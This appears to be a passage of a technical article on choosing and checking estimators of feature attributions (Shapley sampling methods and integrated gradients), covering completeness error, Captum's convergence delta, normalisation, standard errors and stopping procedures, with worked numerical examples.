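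Neither study of regression estimators tested Owen sampling, so its exact place in the new ranking is unknown. Both tested random orders, though, and in Chen and colleagues' benchmark the paired versions of random orders and Owen sampling had similar variances. An estimator with one-eleventh the error of random orders is therefore likely to be more accurate than Owen sampling too, at least on models that trees can approximate.

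### Choosing an estimator

Integrated gradients requires access to the model's gradients, so it cannot be used through an interface that returns only predictions. Any of the coalition estimators will work there. When gradients are available, integrated gradients suits a user who wants to know how the output builds up along the path. It takes the same number of gradient evaluations for ten features as for a million, although each evaluation takes more compute if the model is larger. This makes it the practical choice for individual pixels, where the evaluation budget may not allow even one shared coalition. It is not a substitute for the Shapley value on models with strong interactions, because the two can differ by far more than the error of either estimate.

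Sampling is preferable to integrated gradients for piecewise-constant models, because their gradients are zero and integrated gradients assigns zero to every feature. Tree ensembles do not need sampling, however, because exact algorithms such as TreeSHAP take less time than a good estimate and have no variance. Sampling remains useful for other models with jumps, such as a neural network whose output passes through a threshold.

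For a black-box model, the best choice of method depends on the number of features. With up to about 15 features, evaluating every coalition takes at most 32,768 forward passes, often less compute than sampling to high accuracy. With several dozen features, paired regression is the best-supported default, and if the model is slow, the tree-based adjustment is worth its extra fitting time at $40n$ evaluations or more. With hundreds of features, many of them probably irrelevant, adaptive sampling has the best published results, though nobody has compared it with the newest regression methods on the same data.

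Owen sampling is still useful when simplicity matters. With stratified $q$ and antithetic pairs, it is unbiased and needs no regression. It also stores only one running total per feature, whereas Stratified SVARM stores a number of averages proportional to $n^2$.

Grouping features can make a large problem feasible for these methods. Kolpaczki and colleagues divided each image into 14 regions, which reduces the number of coalitions to 16,384. However, grouping changes the Shapley value itself. In the ten-feature product, the first five features receive 1/2 in total when they are separate players. If they become a single player, there are six players and each receives 1/6. Grouping does not affect integrated gradients, because all features move along the same straight line whether or not they are grouped. The five features receive 1/2 in total either way, so a user can compute attributions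 for individual pixels and then add them up by region.

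## Completeness error and other convergence checks

Whichever estimator a user chooses, the exact attributions are usually unknown, so the user needs indirect evidence that the budget was large enough. Completeness offers the cheapest evidence. The exact attributions sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, which takes two forward passes to compute. The completeness error is the sum of the estimates minus this difference:

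$$E = \sum_i \hat a_i - \bigl(F(x) - F(x')\bigr) = \sum_i \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\hat a_i$ is the estimated attribution of feature $i$ and $\varepsilon_i$ is its error. The second equality holds because the exact attributions of both methods are complete.

At least one attribution is wrong by $|E|/n$ or more. Even when $|E|$ is large, this bound is weak if there are many features. On a 784-pixel image, a completeness error of 5% of the output change guarantees only that some pixel's attribution is wrong by at least 0.006% of that change. When $|E|$ is small, the individual errors may still be large and cancel.

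### What the error measures in each method

For integrated gradients, let $h(t) = \sum_i g_i(t)$ be the sum of the integrands of all features. By the chain rule, $h(t)$ is the derivative of the model's output along the line from baseline to input. A quadrature rule with points $t_k$ and weights $w_k$ therefore has the completeness error

$$E = \sum_k w_k\, h(t_k) - \int_0^1 h(t)\, dt,$$

which is the quadrature error of the summed integrand. Feng and colleagues prove this for the right Riemann sum, and the same argument works for any rule, because sums and integrals are both linear. They take the result as a justification for using completeness error as a proxy for numerical error. However, it covers only the total, not the individual attributions.

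All attributions in the ten-feature product have the same error, so the errors do not cancel in the sum. The right rule with 50 steps gives 0.1103 per feature and a total of 1.103.

For Owen sampling, let $s(q) = \sum_i e_i(q)$, which is the derivative of the expected value of $v$ with respect to $q$. Let $D(T)$ be the sum of all $n$ marginal contributions to a shared coalition $T$. With coalitions $T_{k,m}$ at the grid values $q_k$, the completeness error is

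$$E = \underbrace{\frac1Q \sum_k s(q_k) - \int_0^1 s(q)\, dq}_{\text{grid error}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{QM} \sum_k \sum_m \bigl(D(T_{k,m}) - s(q_k)\bigr)}_{\text{noise}}.$$

With random $q$, only the noise remains.

The check works well on the ten-feature product. A ten-point grid with equal weights gives each feature 0.148 on average, so the attributions sum to 1.48 instead of 1. With 200 shared coalitions at each grid value, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of about 0.04, which is too small to explain the error of 0.48.

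#### Noise under shared coalitions

With 900 random-q coalitions, each attribution in the ten-feature product has a standard deviation of 0.01. If the ten errors were independent, their sum would have a standard deviation of $0.01 \times \sqrt{10} = 0.032$. When all features share the same coalitions, the sum's standard deviation is 0.095.

The difference comes from the full coalition. Two features both contribute 1 to the same coalition only if it contains all ten features, which has probability $\int_0^1 q^{10}\,dq = 1/11$. The covariance of their contributions is $\frac{1}{11} - \frac{1}{100} = 0.081$. Since each contribution has a variance of 0.09, the correlation is 0.90. There are 90 ordered pairs of features, so the variance of the sum for one coalition is

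$$10 \times 0.09 + 90 \times 0.0809 = 8.18,$$

and $\sqrt{8.18/900} = 0.095$. A run of 900 coalitions contains about 82 full ones, give or take 9, and each of them adds 1 to all ten running totals at once.

The completeness error therefore depends on how the program shares coalitions among features, as well as on the accuracy of the attributions. If the program sampled separate coalitions for each feature, every attribution would be just as uncertain, but the typical completeness error would be a third as large.

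### Captum's convergence delta

Captum's convergence delta is the signed completeness error, with one value for each input in a batch. The library's README, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, recommends increasing the number of steps if the absolute value is large.

Captum's code does not set a threshold for "large". Swain and Singhi attribute a threshold of 5% of the output change to Sundararajan and colleagues. A percentage is easier to compare between models than a raw delta, but it becomes unstable when $F(x)$ is close to $F(x')$. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reports the error over a whole data set as a weighted absolute percentage error, which divides the sum of the absolute errors by the sum of the absolute output changes. This prevents a few inputs with almost no output change from dominating the result.

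Even when the delta is a small percentage of the output change, individual attributions can have larger errors that cancel in the sum. In one example from Captum's tutorial, a classifier with 40 inputs has a delta of 0.00014, about 0.2% of the output change of 0.063. But the absolute values of the attributions add up to 0.71, eleven times the net change, so large errors could cancel.

In the tutorial's second ReLU example, the printed attribution is too high by 0.0095 for the first feature and too low by 0.0038 for the second. The delta is the sum of these signed errors, 0.0057, which is 40% smaller than the first feature's error.

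Captum also offers the delta for some methods that use random sampling. PyPI's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* describes GradientShap as averaging gradients at random points between noisy copies of the input and randomly chosen baselines. Its delta therefore includes sampling noise and can change between runs.

#### A delta that stops shrinking

*Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) chose step counts for language models by plotting the delta at nine settings from 100 to 1,500 steps. For the Falcon, Llama and Mistral models, the delta changed little beyond about 500 steps, so the researchers used 500. The Qwen model converged more slowly and erratically, so they used 1,000. Checking that the delta has levelled off is a sensible test of the total, but it does not test the attributions of individual words.

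For ordinary integrated gradients on a differentiable model, the delta should also settle at zero, apart from rounding. A threshold inside the model prevents this. For the decision tree that jumps from 0 to 1, integrated gradients returns zero for both features, so the completeness error is −1 regardless of the number of steps. Dropout, which switches off random units, can have a similar effect if the user forgets to disable it.

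Some variants have a completeness error even when the integration is exact. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) considers attributions that multiply the gradient at each point $t$ by a weight $g(t)$. Summing them gives $\int_0^1 g(t)h(t)\,dt$, so the error tends to

$$\int_0^1 \bigl(g(t) - 1\bigr)\, h(t)\, dt.$$

For the ten-feature product with $g(t) = 2t$, the completeness error is 0.82. But $g(t) = 2t$ satisfies completeness for every linear model, so the paper's claim that completeness requires $g(t) = 1$ wherever the output changes is too strict.

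*Causal Integrated Gradients* has a further source of error because its path follows causal relations between features, and the program estimates the path's direction from differences between neighbouring points. This error also disappears as the points move closer together, but it contributes to the delta until then.

### Errors that cancel

Take $F(x) = x_1 + x_1^3 - x_2^3$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, so the output rises by 1. At the point $(t,t)$ the partial derivatives are $1 + 3t^2$ and $-3t^2$. Integrating them gives attributions of 2 and −1.

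A single midpoint step evaluates both integrands at $t = 1/2$ and returns 1.75 and −0.75. Each attribution is wrong by 0.25, yet they sum to 1. The cubic terms cancel in the summed integrand, which equals 1 everywhere, so any rule whose weights add to 1 has zero completeness error. One step of the right rule gives 4 and −3, which also sum to 1. Multiplying both cubes by 100 raises the midpoint errors to 25 but leaves the total correct.

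Grid bias can cancel in the same way. For $F = x_1x_2x_3 - x_4x_5x_6$, with a baseline of zeros and an input of ones, the Shapley values are 1/3 for the first three features and −1/3 for the others. Ten equally weighted values of $q$ give 0.352 and −0.352 on average. The bias is almost 6% of each attribution, but the expected sum is still the correct value, zero.

Sampling noise can cancel in every single draw. Let

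$$F = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + (x_1 - x_4)(x_2 - x_3),$$

again from zeros to ones. All four Shapley values are 1. If the program draws the coalition $\{1,2\}$, the marginal contributions are 2, 2, 0 and 0. Other coalitions give other values, but their sum is always 4, because whatever the product adds to feature 1 it subtracts from feature 4, and likewise for features 2 and 3. A user who watched only the completeness error would stop after one coalition.

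Something similar happened in a trained network, the digit classifier of Liu and colleagues. At 8 steps, the completeness error was already below 1% of the output change, but on 179 images 8 steps were too few to detect any contribution through the neuron they studied. The missed contributions were probably small, but a researcher interested in that neuron would have got the wrong answer from a run that easily passed the 5% check.

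### When the error is zero by construction

Some methods force the attributions to sum to the correct total whatever the budget. Their completeness error is zero apart from rounding, so it cannot show whether the attributions have converged.

Permutation sampling, which samples random orders of the features, is one of them. Each feature's contribution is the value after it joins minus the value before, so the intermediate values cancel and every order sums to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. In the three-player game, the order 1, 2, 3 gives contributions of 7, 11 and 7, which sum to 25 even though player 3's Shapley value is 34/3, not 7. Of the sampling estimators Chen and colleagues reviewed, they name only permutation sampling and KernelSHAP as guaranteeing completeness. KernelSHAP does so by constraining its regression.

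IDGI, a modification of integrated gradients for reducing noise in image explanations, is also complete at any number of steps. At each step from $x_j$ to $x_{j+1}$, the algorithm by Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, computes the gradient $g$ at $x_j$ and gives feature $i$ the amount

$$\frac{g_i^2}{\sum_k g_k^2}\,\bigl(F(x_{j+1}) - F(x_j)\bigr).$$

The fractions add up to 1, so each step attributes exactly its change in output, and these changes add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. For $x_1 + x_1^3 - x_2^3$, the attributions to $x_1$ and $x_2$ sum to 1 for any number of steps: they are 1 and 0 with one step, 0.92 and 0.08 with two, and approach 0.84 and 0.16 with many. IDGI also does not estimate the same quantity as integrated gradients. Because of the squares, it gives both features a positive share here, whereas integrated gradients gives $x_2$ an attribution of −1.

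#### Additive efficient normalisation

A program can make any set of attributions complete by subtracting an equal share of the completeness error from each:

$$\tilde a_i = \hat a_i - \frac{E}{n}.$$

This is additive efficient normalisation, which *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) gives in matrix form. Chen and colleagues recommend it as a final step for random-q sampling.

*FastSHAP* (2021) proves that normalisation never increases the Euclidean distance from the true Shapley values. The attributions that sum to the correct total form a flat surface, and normalisation moves the estimate to the nearest point on it. The true values lie on the same surface, so the movement is at right angles to the remaining error, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

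$$\sum_i \varepsilon_i^2 = \sum_i \tilde\varepsilon_i^{\,2} + \frac{E^2}{n},$$

where $\tilde\varepsilon_i$ is the error after normalisation. (The closed form in the paper's appendix has a minus sign where its algorithm correctly has a plus.) The proof applies equally to integrated gradients.

The benefit of normalisation depends on how much of the error the features share. The table gives standard deviations for the ten-feature product with 900 random-q coalitions per feature.

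| Coalitions | Completeness error | One attribution | One attribution, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all features | 0.095 | 0.0100 | 0.0030 |
| Separate for each feature | 0.032 | 0.0100 | 0.0095 |

With shared coalitions most of the noise is common to all ten features, and normalisation removes it.

The guarantee covers only the total squared error, so normalisation can make individual attributions less accurate. Suppose the ten-feature product has an eleventh input that the model ignores. The ten-point grid correctly gives this input zero and gives each of the others 0.148. Normalisation lowers the others to 0.104 and reduces the total squared error from 0.023 to 0.002, but it also changes the ignored input's attribution to −0.044.

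A weighted correction reduces this problem. *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (2024) makes larger adjustments to attributions with higher estimated variance, and notes that the SHAP toolkit does something similar. If the model ignores a feature, that feature's attribution has no estimated variance and stays close to zero. The Euclidean guarantee does not extend to the weighted correction, because the correction can shift an accurate attribution to compensate for an error elsewhere.

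The *FastSHAP* experiments illustrate that completeness and accuracy are only loosely connected. FastSHAP trains a neural network to predict Shapley values directly. Normalising its predictions afterwards reduced their mean distance from the reference values by 19% on census data, from 0.0501 to 0.0406, but by only 0.2% on bankruptcy data. Without normalisation, penalising the completeness error during training increased the distance on both data sets, from 0.0501 to 0.0513 on the census data and from 0.0408 to 0.0474 on the bankruptcy data.

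### Checks on individual attributions

#### Standard errors from batches

To measure sampling noise, a user can divide the budget into batches:

1. Run $B$ independent batches of equal size and keep the attributions from each.
2. Average them over the batches to get the final estimate.
3. For each feature, compute the standard deviation of the $B$ batch results and divide it by $\sqrt{B}$.

The result is the feature's standard error, which is itself uncertain by about 24% with ten batches and about 13% with 30. This requires no extra model evaluations, because the batches together form the final estimate.

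For q-stratified sampling, each batch should be one or more full passes over all parts of the interval. Treating every coalition as an independent draw would include the variation across $q$ that stratification has removed. On the ten-feature product with ten parts, this would make the estimated standard error about a third too large.

Standard errors do not measure grid bias. With 200 coalitions at each of ten grid values, repeated runs on the ten-feature product give an estimate of about 0.148 with a standard error of 0.004, but the true value is more than 11 standard errors away. The completeness error does reveal the bias in this case.

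The completeness error can also reveal that a run has missed rare, large contributions. With ten shared random-q coalitions, there is a 13% chance that none contains nine or more of the ten features. In that case, every attribution and estimated standard error is zero, but the completeness error is −1. Chen and colleagues mention methods that stop once the estimated variance falls below a threshold. Such methods need a minimum sample size, or they will stop too early on runs like this.

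#### Doubling the grid or the steps

To estimate discretisation error, the user runs the estimator with $m$ steps and again with $2m$, then compares each attribution. If the error is proportional to $1/m$, doubling $m$ halves it, so the change between the two runs is about as large as the error remaining at $2m$. On the ten-feature product, the right rule gives 0.1103 at 50 steps and 0.1051 at 100, so the change is 0.0052, and the remaining error is 0.0051. For midpoint and trapezoid sums on smooth models, the remaining error is about a third of the change.

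When the number of steps doubles from $m$ to $2m$, the right Riemann sum and the trapezoid rule reuse all their earlier points, so a program that stores its gradients needs to compute only $m$ new ones. Midpoint and Gauss–Legendre rules require $2m$ new gradients.

Doubling $Q$ tests whether an Owen grid is fine enough. On the ten-feature product with equal weights, going from 10 to 20 grid values lowers the expected attribution from 0.148 to 0.122. This change of 0.026 is close to the remaining bias of 0.022. With two coalitions per grid value, however, sampling noise at $Q = 10$ has a standard deviation of 0.042, which is larger than the change, so the user should compare each change with its standard error. Random-q and q-stratified sampling have no grid bias, so they do not need this check.

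The doubling check can fail if both runs miss the same feature of the model. Liu and colleagues still found only zeros at 16 steps on 38 images of digits. With a right Riemann sum, going from 8 to 16 steps would have shown no change on those images. Checking two doublings in a row is therefore safer than checking one.

#### Correlations and rankings

*GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for inspecting graph-based models of the Earth system, compares attributions computed with $m$ and $2m$ steps by their correlation. Its developers tracked this correlation, ranking agreement and completeness error for 50 random targets and for the 50 with the largest prediction errors. Their main figures use only four steps, and they note that completeness still varies considerably with so few. They repeated the attributions with 64 steps for one case study, Hurricane Laura.

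A correlation does not detect an error that multiplies all attributions by the same factor. For $F = x_1 x_2^2 x_3^3$, with a baseline of zeros and an input of ones, the right rule gives attributions in the correct ratio of 1 to 2 to 3 for any number of steps. The correlation between the attributions at four and eight steps is therefore exactly 1, although they sum to 1.90 and 1.41 instead of 1. Completeness error does detect this scaling error.

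If only the most important features matter, the user can compare rankings with a reference run on a much larger budget:

1. Compute the reference attributions and list the $k$ features with the largest absolute values.
2. Make the same list at the smaller budget.
3. Divide the number of features on both lists by $k$.

Liu and colleagues preferred this top-$k$ overlap to measures of the whole ranking because many of the contributions in their study were zero or nearly zero, and the order among those means little. The values themselves also need to be compared, since inaccurate values can still produce the correct ranking. The reference also has some error, so it needs enough steps or coalitions to make that error negligible.

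Rankings may never settle when features are tied. All ten features of the product have the same Shapley value, so two independent runs would agree on only 30% of their top three on average, whatever the budget. A more informative check is to compare the difference between the $k$-th and the next attribution with its standard error, which can also be estimated from the batches. Shared coalitions reduce this error. With 900 shared coalitions, the difference between two features has a standard deviation of 0.0045, compared with 0.014 for separate coalitions.

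#### Exact values

When $n$ is small, the best check on a Shapley estimate is to evaluate all $2^n$ coalitions and apply the Shapley formula. For a larger model, a user can test the code on a reduced problem by holding all but about ten features at their baseline values. This test doesn't show whether the sampling budget is large enough for the full model, which may contain interactions that the reduced one lacks.

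Tree ensembles allow a larger test, because the Interventional TreeSHAP algorithm computes their baseline Shapley values exactly. Chen and colleagues used these values as the reference in their benchmark.

### When to stop

For Shapley values, the checks combine into the following procedure:

1. If the budget covers all $2^n$ coalitions, evaluate them and stop.
2. Otherwise, choose a tolerance $\tau$ for the error in one attribution, for example a tenth of the smallest attribution that would matter.
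3. Run at least ten batches of q-stratified sampling with shared coalitions. Keep the attributions and their sum from each batch.
4. Compute the standard errors of every attribution and of the sum. If the completeness error exceeds three of its own standard errors, look for bias or a programming error.
5. If the largest standard error $\sigma$ exceeds $\tau/2$, multiply the number of batches by $(2\sigma/\tau)^2$ and return to step 4.
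6. If the conclusion depends on a ranking, check the gap at the cut-off against its standard error.
7. Record the completeness error, then normalise the attributions.

If the software allows only a fixed grid, the user should also double $Q$ until no attribution changes by more than $\tau$ beyond the change expected from noise.

For integrated gradients, the procedure is as follows:

1. Switch off all random components of the model and choose a tolerance for each attribution and for the total. Start with 50 steps.
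2. Compute the attributions and the completeness error.
3. Double the number of steps. Record the new completeness error, the largest change in any attribution and, if the ranking matters, the top-$k$ overlap.
4. Stop when all of these meet their tolerances for two doublings in a row.
5. If the completeness error levels off above its tolerance, look for a threshold in the model or a fault in the code, because more steps will not help.

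Starting from 50 steps, two doublings take 350 gradient evaluations, or about 200 if the rule can reuse its points. That is a lot of computation for thousands of inputs. A user can instead run the full procedure on a sample that includes inputs the model predicts badly, as *GNN-VIEW* did, and adopt the largest step count required for any of them. The completeness error then provides a quick check on the remaining inputs, and any input that fails it goes through the full procedure.
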